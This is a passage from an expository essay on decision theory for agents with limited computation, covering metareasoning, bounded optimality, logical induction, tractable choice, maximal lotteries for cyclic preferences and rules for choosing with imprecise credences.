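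| Full analysis | 10 | 90 | 88 | 70 |

The full analysis is best in the laboratory and the quick rule is best in an emergency. But if the doctor spent two minutes choosing between them in an emergency, she would end up with 79, less than if she had acted at once. Horvitz therefore suggests making some of these comparisons when the system is being designed. He also recommends methods that steadily refine their answer, because the agent can stop them at any time and use their latest answer.

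With such a method, the agent has to keep deciding whether to continue. In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed estimating how much the choice would improve if the agent made one more computation and then acted. The agent subtracts the value lost to the delay, makes the computation with the highest net value, and acts when no computation has a positive net value. Suppose each minute spent on the calculation about B loses 0.5, and the calculation has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in any given minute. The expected gain from one more minute is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent continues until it has the answer, for an average net gain of about 0.33. If the chance were 20 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.4, less than the 0.5 lost, and the agent would take A immediately.

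One-step estimates undervalue computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent receives a payoff of 1 for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and has no idea of the answer. Each run of a calculation reduces the payoff by 0.012 and is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other runs. The first run raises the agent's chance of being right from 50 to 60 per cent. A second run adds nothing, because if it agrees with the first the answer stays the same, and if it disagrees the chance returns to 50 per cent. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore stops after the first run and nets 0.588 on average. If it committed to seven runs and followed the majority, it would be right 71 per cent of the time and net about 0.626. Looking two steps ahead avoids this mistake but takes more computation, and in other problems the agent would need to look further.

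### Choosing a program instead of an act

In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of its individual acts. Under their proposal, a program is boundedly optimal if it is the best in some set of programs with limited resources, as summarised in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023).

Suppose an agent often has to choose between A and B. In 60 per cent of cases the calculation is easy and takes 1 unit of computation, and in the rest it is hard and takes 4.

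| Program | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always finish the calculation | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Calculate, but give up and take A after spending 1 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Spend 0.5 to find out whether the case is hard, and calculate only if it is easy | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The best of these programs stops after one unit of effort, even though it wastes that effort in every hard case. The last program computes how long to compute, and its score accounts for the effort this takes. The agent faces no regress, since it only has to run its program.

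The designer now has to find the program. Oesterheld and colleagues note that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. Wilson's finite automaton is a rare case in which someone has characterised the best rule for a given amount of memory. Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently hard problems.

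### Improving plans piece by piece

In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argues that agents with realistic limits should not search for the best option. An act such as buying a train ticket makes sense only as part of a plan, so the agent should choose plans and let them determine its acts. But it can't simply choose the plan with the highest expected utility, because a plan for the whole year will usually be worth more than a plan for this afternoon, and the two may not compete.

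Pollock's solution is to judge each plan by what it adds to the agent's master plan, which combines all the plans the agent has adopted. Suppose the master plan includes going to the market on Saturday morning, which is worth 4. Visiting a friend that morning is worth 6, but the agent would miss the market, so the visit adds only 2. Stopping at the library on the way to the market is worth 3 and adds all 3. The agent assumes that the values of its plans add up unless it finds that the plans interfere with each other, so it doesn't have to check every combination.

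There may be no best master plan, and even if there is one, finding it would take too much computation. The agent therefore starts with a good master plan and changes it whenever it finds an improvement. Unlike satisficing, this requires no aspiration level. The agent also doesn't have to work out the best time to stop planning, because it can act on its current plan whenever it needs to.

This is a practical answer to the regress, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. If the agent could improve its Saturday only by changing three plans together, and changing any one of them alone would make things worse, it might never find the improvement. It also still has to decide how long to look for better plans.

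### Charging for computation

In another approach, computation itself can lower the agent's utility. In a model by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, which Halpern and colleagues review, the agent chooses an algorithm, and the agent's utility depends on what the algorithm does and how complex it is. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program size or even the difficulty of thinking of the algorithm.

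In one example, an agent is given a number below 2^40 and can call it prime, call it composite, or pass. A correct answer is worth 10 units of utility and passing is worth 1, but the agent loses 10 if its algorithm takes more than 2^20 (about a million) steps. Suppose the agent is sure that an algorithm is always right and thinks it has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Running the algorithm to the end has an expected utility of 10 − 10/3 ≈ 6.7. Adding a clock that makes the algorithm pass just before the deadline if it hasn't finished raises this to (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 1 = 7.

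For any particular number, though, the best algorithm immediately prints the correct answer. An agent that knew all of mathematics would choose that algorithm. Halpern and colleagues represent an agent without that knowledge by giving it credences over states that include mathematically impossible ones, such as a state in which 91 is prime.

The model also explains why people pay for information that isn't directly about what they want to know. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1 million, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's credences about the secret number, but it cuts the time needed to try every possible combination, at one per second, from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

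First impressions can matter more when reading each piece of evidence lowers an agent's payoff. If every signal is right 60 per cent of the time and reading one lowers the payoff by 0.012, an agent that fixes the number of signals in advance will read seven and ignore the rest, as with the repeated calculation. Psychologists have found that people also give early evidence too much weight. A good test of whether the effort of reading explains this bias would be to make the evidence easier to read and see whether the bias shrinks.

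Halpern and Pass's model requires probabilities for the results of computations that the agent hasn't finished. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that credences formed with limited computation cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because making them do so takes computation. Ranking every available algorithm by expected utility would also usually take more work than solving the original problem. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why an agent uses a certain method than for helping the agent find one.

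### Paying to depart from habit

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun measure the cost of a decision by how far it moves the agent from its habits. In their 2013 model, the agent has a default probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x. Deliberation changes this to p(x), and the agent chooses the new probabilities to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is the expected utility. The second, known as relative entropy, measures how much p differs from p₀, and 1/β is the price of each unit of difference. The best probabilities are

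p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) over all the options, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax rule. It is optimal because the quantity to maximise equals (ln Z)/β minus 1/β times the relative entropy of p from these probabilities. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose two options are worth 5 and 4, the default probabilities are equal, and β is 1. Choosing at random nets 4.5. Always choosing the better option nets only 4.31, because the penalty for departing from the default is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The softmax rule chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time and nets 4.62. If the default is instead to pick the worse option 90 per cent of the time, the rule chooses the better one only 23 per cent of the time. With either default, the probability of choosing the better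 option approaches 1 as β rises.

With equal default probabilities, the rule is Luce's model with weights e^(βU). An investigator therefore can't tell from one set of choices whether the agent is making random errors or saving computation. She could learn more by changing the agent's habits or the time it has to decide.

Relative entropy is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Suppose an agent faces 1,024 doors and by default is equally likely to open any of them. If it instead always opens the right one, the relative entropy of its choice from the default is ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats. This figure is the same whether a sign marks the right door or the agent has to factorise a large number to find it.

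Calculating the softmax probabilities directly also requires the utility of every option. An agent that knows the highest possible utility can avoid this by drawing options from its default probabilities until it accepts one. It accepts each draw with probability e^(β(U − highest U)), where U is the utility of the option drawn. This produces exactly the same choice probabilities. In the example with two options, it takes about 1.5 draws on average, but if only one door in 1,024 is any good and β is large, it takes about 1,000.

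### What tractable choices look like

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which patterns of choice a computer could produce in a reasonable time. His agents make many decisions at once, like a shopper filling a basket or an investor buying dozens of assets. Choices are tractable if the time they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description.

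Suppose the agent treats its decisions as interchangeable, like an investor who cares equally about income from every asset. Camara proves that if its choices are tractable and maximise expected utility, its utility function must be a sum of separate utilities, one for each decision. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. An agent with such a utility function chooses as if it considered each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If it cares about its total income, it must be risk-neutral, because only a linear function of a total splits into such a sum.

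Fifty decisions with two options each allow over 10^15 combinations. If the utilities add up, 50 comparisons are enough to find the best combination. If the value of each decision depends on all the others, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

Narrow bracketing can be costly. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981, most people preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. Most also preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together these choices give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

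*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68 to 78 per cent of participants in its experiments as narrow bracketers and only 6 to 13 per cent as broad bracketers, who consider their decisions together. These results fit Camara's prediction but don't show that limited computation is the cause. His theorem is about how difficulty grows with the number of decisions, so it can't explain why people bracket narrowly when they face only two, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

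When decisions are not interchangeable, tractable choices can account for some connections between the decisions. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and winter coats. She can decide what she would buy in each place, treating sunscreen and coats separately, and then choose where to live. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

He expresses the limit on connections using a graph with a node for each decision. A line joins two decisions if, with all the others fixed, the agent's utility cannot be split into a part that depends only on one and a part that depends only on the other. In the example, lines join location to sunscreen and location to coats, but not sunscreen to coats. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of nodes, all joined to each other, that can be made by merging joined nodes and deleting others. If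 a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP holds, expected utility maximisation is tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

An agent whose real goal has too many connections may be able to guarantee itself a higher payoff by violating the axioms than by maximising a simpler utility function, which would satisfy them exactly. Camara proves that, for many goals, no tractable way of maximising a simpler function guarantees any fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff, however small, while some tractable methods that violate the axioms guarantee at least half of it.

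A seating problem illustrates how a crude method can guarantee at least half the best result on average. Suppose a host wants to divide her guests between two tables so that she separates as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Finding the best arrangement is hard when there are many guests. If she tosses a coin for each guest, every quarrelling pair has an even chance of being separated, so on average she separates half of them, which is at least half as many as the best arrangement separates. She will sometimes choose an arrangement when a better one was available, so she isn't maximising a utility function that counts separated pairs.

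One objection to *Tractable Choice* is that it requires a method to be fast even in the worst case. Camara replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 per cent of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could sensibly stop it after a minute and choose something worse if it had not finished. But standard expected utility theory requires the best choice every time, so the objection is to the theory's definition of rationality. That reply seems right. The axioms may still describe an ideal agent, but a limited agent shouldn't pursue consistency for its own sake if that means giving up most of what it wants.

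### Credences about mathematics

An agent that can't finish a calculation needs a way to act on its uncertainty about the answer. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a standard for credences about mathematics. They treat the credences as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that run within a time limit. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, and a separate process proves more theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

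Suppose half of a series of remote binary digits of pi are 1s, but the reasoner always has a credence of 0.3 that the next one is a 1. A trader could profit without limit by buying shares in that outcome every day. Credences that meet the standard must therefore approach 0.5 if no fast program can predict the digits. For a series of provable statements that a fast program can list, the credences approach 1, often long before the statements are proved.

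*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation the reasoner will need for a given task, or put an upper limit on what the reasoner can do. Using the credences to maximise expected utility also causes trouble, because the agent needs credences about what would happen if it took options it never takes. Bets on those outcomes can't be settled, so the market never corrects the credences.

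### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the agent only on the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given, and it aims only for a high reward from the current decision.

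A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as every program that runs within a certain time limit. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements.

1. No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
2. Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent tests it by taking the options it recommends, and the hypothesis's record over the rounds in which the agent rejects it falls without limit.

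A hypothesis's record is the total reward from its tests minus the sum of its promises. The agent may therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis's attractive promises only if the rewards have repeatedly fallen short of its promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure amount x, which varies, or a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi. No program available to the agent can predict the digits better than chance. If a hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises x, the agent receives exactly x whenever it follows the recommendation. The hypothesis's record therefore stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x.

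Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet earns 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. So in the long run the agent must estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5, and by the first requirement it must also earn that much on average. It can do so only by almost always betting when x is below 0.5 and almost always taking the sure amount when x is above 0.5.

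Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents are possible by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for betting on pi soon loses its wealth, but its allowance eventually lets it bid again, so the agent keeps testing it instead of rejecting it for good.

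This agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this if, infinitely often, it has at least two options and estimates its reward at below 1. If the agent had no extra time, a hypothesis could repeat its calculation, promise a reward of 1 and recommend an option the agent was not going to take, so the agent would never test the hypothesis.

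They also prove that any agent that meets the standard does well in the long run:

- If a fast program can identify an option that pays at least a certain amount in each round, the agent earns at least that amount on average. It therefore avoids sure losses in the long run.
- If an option's rewards are unpredictable but have a known average, the agent earns at least that average.
- When two such agents play a game repeatedly, each earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. They can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives both more than this, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

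The standard works even when the world contains a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can take either 0.5 for certain or a box that contains 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew which option it was about to take would prefer the other, so no agent can both predict itself perfectly and choose the better option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5.

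Many theories of learning instead require the agent to minimise regret, the difference between what it earned and what another option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case where this is a mistake. Option 1 pays 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent chooses option 1, and option 2 pays 0.25 plus three quarters of that probability. An agent that always chooses option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because option 1 would also have paid 0.25.

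All these guarantees concern the limit and do not restrict any single decision. An agent could choose the bet on pi over a sure 0.6 in each of its first billion rounds and still meet the standard. Learning can also be extremely slow. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the i-th hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t. If the tenth hypothesis starts with nothing, it cannot bid 0.5 until more than 10^21 rounds have passed. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) cuts this to about 660 rounds, but lets the agent overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

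Oesterheld and colleagues accept that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Their standard is a good test of a learning procedure that will face many similar decisions, but it offers no guidance to an agent with one bet to make and no experience of similar bets.

### Repairing beliefs locally

Limited computation also affects how an agent corrects beliefs that contradict each other. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's beliefs as a network of probabilities that need not agree. The network's inconsistency is the smallest total mismatch between those beliefs and any single probability distribution, measured by relative entropy and weighted by the agent's confidence in each belief. Computing this is intractable in general, so at each step the agent attends to part of the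 network and adjusts only the beliefs under its control.

Suppose a forecast gives a credence of 0.7 in rain and a barometer gives 0.3, and the agent trusts them equally. The closest single credence is 0.5, and the inconsistency is about 0.17. If the agent attends to both but can change only the belief based on the barometer, it removes the inconsistency by raising that belief to 0.7.

Now suppose the agent is also certain that a picnic will go ahead if and only if the weather is dry, and has a credence of 0.7 in the picnic, which amounts to a credence of 0.3 in rain. Before the repair, two of its three beliefs favoured dry weather and one favoured rain. Afterwards, two favour rain and one favours dry weather, so the total inconsistency is unchanged. Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one inconsistency can create others. Their algorithm also needs a separate procedure to choose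 what the agent attends to next, which raises the question of how much computation to use for that choice.

### Refining what the agent wants

An agent can also spend time working out what it wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents that divide an option into more specific versions and value each separately. Suppose an agent's best option is a holiday in Italy, which it values at 6. It thinks reflection is equally likely to show that the coast and the mountains are both worth 6, or that one is worth 8 and the other 4. It would gain nothing in the first case and 2 in the second, where it could choose the version worth 8. Its expected gain is therefore 1, and it should reflect if the time this takes is worth less than that to it.

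London and Mohseni prove that refining the agent's best option, by dividing it into more specific versions, has positive expected value if the refinement uses no resources and two conditions hold. The agent must think the versions might differ in value, and its current valuation must equal the average valuation it expects to have after reflection. The second condition excludes an agent that expects reflection to mislead it, for example because it would make excuses for doing what is easiest. The agent must also be able to choose between the versions. Dividing a bus journey into one with heavy traffic and one with light traffic would not help a passenger who can't control the traffic.

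If each refinement lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount, the agent should continue as long as it expects the next one to gain at least that much. London and Mohseni prove that this one-step rule is optimal if the expected gains steadily shrink towards zero. That assumption excludes problems like the repeated calculation, where the second run gained nothing but the second and third together were worth doing.

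Refinement can sometimes settle a conflict between values without weighing them against each other. For example, an agent that cares about honesty and kindness may have to choose between telling a colleague about a mistake, which is more honest, and staying silent, which is kinder. On reflection, it might split the first option into two, telling him in a meeting or telling him privately, and find that telling him privately is both more honest and kinder than silence. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of revealing such an option, provided the agent's uncertainty allows for one. If refinement doesn't reveal one, the agent still has to choose between honesty and kindness.

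## Choosing when no option is stably best

An agent that has thought for as long as was worthwhile may still find that no option stays best. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different rules. The agent's preferences may form a cycle, so that whichever option it considers, it prefers another. It may have a range of credences or values, some of which favour one option and some another. Or its inclination to choose an option may be evidence that the option is bad.

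### Narrowing down a cycle

The agent discussed earlier picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent and C over A 60 per cent, perhaps because its ranking varies between occasions. It now has to choose from all three. Most methods for making this choice come from voting theory, because majority preferences can also form a cycle, as they did with the three experts. The same mathematics applies to a single agent if its choice rates replace vote shares.

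The top cycle is the smallest group of options such that the agent prefers every option in the group to every option outside it. The agent counts as preferring one option to another if it picks it more than half the time. According to Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, several researchers came up with the idea independently, so it is also called the Smith set, Good set and GETCHA. It is easy to compute, because an option belongs to it if a chain of preferences leads from that option to every other. If the only options are A, B and C, and the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then all three belong. A fourth option that the agent liked less than each of these would be left out.

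The top cycle can include options that are plainly worse than others. Suppose D is the same as B except that it costs £1 more. The agent always picks B over D, but it usually picks D over C, C over A, and A over B, so D belongs to the top cycle. Brandt and Lederer think this drawback is tolerable in elections, because a large electorate almost never agrees unanimously that one candidate is worse than another, and usually some candidate beats all the others. A single agent can't rely on that, since anyone can offer it a worse copy of something it likes.

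The agent can avoid the problem by discarding such options first. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, give an agent two sets of preferences. One contains only the comparisons the agent finds easy, which are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The other contains all its choices between pairs and may have cycles. The two sets must be consistent with each other, so if the agent picks C over A and finds A obviously better than E, it must also pick C over E. When it faces a larger choice, the agent discards every option that is obviously worse than another available one, then takes the top cycle of the rest. In the example, it would discard D and keep A, B and C.

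An observer can't see which comparisons the agent finds easy, but Nishimura's *The transitive core* (2018) shows how to infer a reliable ranking from the choices alone. Its test ranks X above Y only if the agent picks X over every option that it picks Y over, and if every option that it picks over X is also one that it picks over Y. A doesn't rank above B, because the agent picks C over A but not over B. B does rank above D, which is the one comparison in the example that nobody would dispute.

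### Maximal lotteries

The agent still has three options left. In 1984 the voting theorist Peter Fishburn proposed choosing at random in such cases, with probabilities that form a maximal lottery. The margin of one option over another is the rate at which the agent picks the first minus the rate at which it picks the second. Here A beats B by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.2. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every option is zero or more. In this case, the maximal lottery picks A 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent.

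| Opponent | Average margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0 |
| B | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0 |
| C | 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The lottery ties with each option, so it also ties with any other lottery over them. A lottery with equal chances would lose to A by about 0.07.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) explains why a maximal lottery always exists, using a game in which two players each name an option and the player who names the preferred one wins the margin of preference from the other. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a strategy that never loses on average, and this strategy is the maximal lottery. A computer can find it quickly by linear programming, a method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. The maximal lottery is almost always unique. If the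 agent prefers one option to all the others, the lottery gives that option a probability of 1.

Maximal lotteries have two advantages over a random pick from the top cycle. They never select D, since B is better in every relevant respect, and adding near-duplicates of one option doesn't change the other options' chances. If C came in red and blue, picking from the top cycle with equal chances would reduce A's chance from a third to a quarter. The maximal lottery would leave A at 40 per cent and B at 20 per cent, and would divide C's 40 per cent between the two colours. Brandl and colleagues prove that, under some mild conditions, this is the only rule that both treats duplicates this way and selects a lottery for a whole electorate whenever it selects that lottery for each of two halves.

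But the lottery can give an option a lower probability when the agent comes to like it more. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the agent came to pick C over A 70 per cent of the time instead of 60, each option would get a third, so C's chance would fall from 40 to 33 per cent and B's would rise from 20 to 33. As C gets stronger against A, the lottery gives more weight to B because B beats C. That makes sense for a player facing an opponent, but it is strange advice for an agent that only wants to get what it likes.

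### Do choice rates measure strength of preference?

The maximal lottery treats a margin of 0.4 as twice as important as a margin of 0.2. In some cases, though, the rate at which an agent chooses one option over another measures how reliably it prefers that option, not how strongly. Most people would pick $10.01 over $10 every time, though they hardly care about the difference, and someone might be evenly split between two careers even though a great deal depends on the choice.

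Choice rates do measure differences in utility in noisy single-utility models, but the rates 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 are inconsistent with those models. The mixture of orderings justifies the lottery better. If the agent's ranking varies between occasions, its rankings are like voters, and the margins reflect how often each side wins. The lottery is then a compromise that weights the rankings by how common they are and ignores how much is at stake under each one.

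An investigator who trusts only the direction of each preference can replace every margin with 1 or −1, as several researchers cited by Brandl and colleagues have done. The maximal lottery for any cycle of three options then gives each option a one-third chance. Fishburn also allowed other ways of converting the margins. If the agent cubed them, A and C would each have a 47 per cent chance and B would have 6 per cent. The choices themselves do not determine which conversion is right.

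The lottery's probabilities also depend on rates that the investigator can only estimate. If an agent picks C over A 60 per cent of the time, there is about a 13 per cent chance that it will pick C fewer than ten times in 20 choices. If the other two rates come out as expected, the investigator would then conclude that A beats every other option, and the lottery would select A with certainty.

### Reasons to randomise

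When half of a group wants one thing and half wants another, the group has a good reason to toss a coin, because any other method would favour one side. That reason doesn't apply to a single agent with conflicting rankings, because the agent doesn't owe fairness to its own rankings. If a lottery selects B, the agent still prefers A to B, and being drawn at random doesn't make B any better.

There are better reasons to choose at random in some circumstances. Randomizing stops an opponent from predicting the agent's choice and taking advantage of it. When the agent makes the same choice repeatedly, it can treat the probabilities as shares, as Brandl and colleagues suggest for time and budgets. An agent that chooses lunch every day could have A on two days in five, B on one and C on two. But for a single choice with no opponent, the agent seems to do just as well if it discards the obviously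 worse options in the top cycle, picks any of the rest and keeps to it.

*Multicriteria Efficiency with Arbitrary Finite Sets and Cyclic Preferences* (1988) proves that even if an agent compares options on several attributes and has cyclic preferences about each one, there is always a lottery that no other lottery dominates. The proof assumes that the agent compares lotteries by averages like those in the table, which is one way to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to cyclic preferences.

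An agent with little computing power can approximate a maximal lottery without knowing any of its choice rates. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a voter draws two balls, and the option she prefers wins. She relabels the losing ball to match the winner and returns both to the urn. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random option, because otherwise only one option would eventually be left. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the urn is large and random relabelling is rare, the winners come close to following a maximal lottery in the long run.

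The process doesn't require transitive preferences, so a single agent could run it on its own choices. In the example, it would select A in about 40 per cent of the rounds. It also adapts when preferences change, because only the urn's current contents affect what happens next. However, it may need many balls and many rounds, and in the meantime it can select options that are plainly bad. It suits an agent that makes the same small choice thousands of times.

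### Choosing with a range of credences

Suppose the agent has poor evidence about the weather, and its credence in rain is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent can choose a bet that pays 10 if it rains, a bet that pays 10 if it is dry, or a guaranteed 4.5.

| Option | Expected utility if the credence in rain is 0.4 | Expected utility if it is 0.7 | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 4 | 7 | 4 |
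| Bet on dry weather | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4.5 for sure | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Three well-known rules give different answers.

- Maximality permits an option unless some other option is better under every credence in the range. It permits all three here. The bet on rain is worse than the sure 4.5 at a credence of 0.4, and the bet on dry weather is worse at 0.7, so neither bet rules out the sure payment.
- E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best under at least one credence in the range. It excludes the sure 4.5, because at every credence one of the bets is worth at least 5.
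- Maximin selects the option with the highest expected utility under the least favourable credence. It selects the sure 4.5.

Supporters of maximality argue that it excludes an option only when the agent can name a better one. If the agent takes the sure payment of 4.5, a critic can't say which bet it should have taken instead. Supporters of E-admissibility reply that taking the payment is still a mistake, because at least one of the bets is better whatever the right credence is. The agent knows this in advance, even though it doesn't know which bet is better.

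Maximin appeals to an agent that needs a guarantee. If the range reflects ignorance, the agent has no grounds for hoping that the favourable end is correct. But maximin depends only on the worst value of each option, so it would still select the sure payment if that were only 4.01, against a bet on rain worth between 4 and 7. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, used a maximin test only to choose among the options that E-admissibility permits. An agent following this combined rule bets on rain, which is worth at least 4, instead of on dry weather, which may be worth only 3. This seems the best available answer here, since caution only breaks ties and does not override all the agent's credences.

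If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, its expected utility is 5 whatever its credence in rain. Maximality then also excludes the sure 4.5, and maximin selects the coin. But if the toss picks the bet on rain, the expected utility of that bet could be as low as 4, so an agent that applies maximin again will now prefer the sure 4.5. The coin therefore helps only if the agent can commit itself to the result.

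The same rules work when the agent's values are unsettled. *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2009) starts from a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function, and permits every option that is best under at least one pair. An agent whose values shift with the wording of a question could use one utility function for each wording. Maximin is harder to apply because it compares the lowest score under one utility function with the lowest under another. Doubling every utility in one function would not change any decision based on that function alone, but it could change which option maximin selects. Maximality and E-admissibility compare options only within each function, so they don't need the functions to share a scale.

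Thinking harder won't always narrow an agent's range of probabilities and utilities. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, describes a graduate deciding whether to go to medical school. She doesn't know how likely she is to succeed or how much she would like being a doctor, and she would learn more from a week in a hospital than from another week of thinking. Weirich argues that even an ideal agent with unlimited time to reflect could be in her position, because reflection can't replace missing evidence or experience.

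These rules require different amounts of computation. For maximality, the agent compares options in pairs, so it only has to check the extreme points of its range, which are 0.4 and 0.7 in the example. Checking only those points isn't enough for E-admissibility. If the sure payment were 5.5, the bet on dry weather would be best at 0.4 and the bet on rain at 0.7, but the sure payment would be best between 0.45 and 0.55, so an agent that checked only the extreme points would wrongly exclude it.

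Replacing the whole range with a list of sample distributions can take a huge amount of computation. Troffaes calculates how many distributions are always enough to keep the total error in the probabilities below 0.2. The number is about 2,000 for four possible states of the world and over 10^17 for 16. These are upper limits, and particular problems may need far fewer. An agent that describes the range with linear constraints doesn't need the list, because it can use linear programming to check whether each option is ever best.

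### Should credences be exact?

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational agent never has a range of credences. Suppose an agent's credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and it knows that someone is about to offer it two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if it is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. Taking both wins $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is clearly a mistake.

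An agent with an exact credence never makes this mistake. It takes the first bet if its credence in rain is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. For an agent whose credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. If this agent considers the bets one at a time, maximality and E-admissibility permit it to refuse each of them, and maximin requires it to refuse both.

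Elga also considers rules that avoid this result. Under one, the agent acts on the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and takes both bets. But people defend ranges because they think poor evidence can't support any particular number, and this rule makes the agent act exactly as if the evidence supported 0.45. The midpoint also depends on the scale. If the agent expressed the same range in odds, from 1/9 to 4, the midpoint would correspond to a credence of about 0.67. Neither objection matters much to a designer. The agent that stores one representative for each cell of credences already follows something like the midpoint rule to save memory.

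Levi accepts that a rational agent may refuse both bets. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, other supporters of probability ranges may have had non-ideal agents in mind, in which case Elga's argument doesn't apply to their view.

Another reply is that the agent should choose a plan for both bets together. Under every credence, taking both is worth $5 more than taking neither, so maximality and E-admissibility exclude the plan of refusing both. Elga objects that once the agent has refused the first bet, the second has the same payoffs as if it had been the only bet offered. It is hard to see why the earlier refusal should oblige the agent to accept the second bet. A bounded agent has a practical answer, since remembering the refusal takes one bit of memory and saves it $5. Whether past choices should bind an agent in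 this way also matters for longer series of choices.

One can also interpret the range as vagueness. On this view, the agent has no settled credence but could equally well have any of many exact ones. Given any of them, it should take at least one of the bets, so it is settled that refusing both is wrong, although it isn't settled which bet the agent has to take. This explains the mistake without giving up ranges, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to take the first bet.

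### Exact preferences that nothing determines

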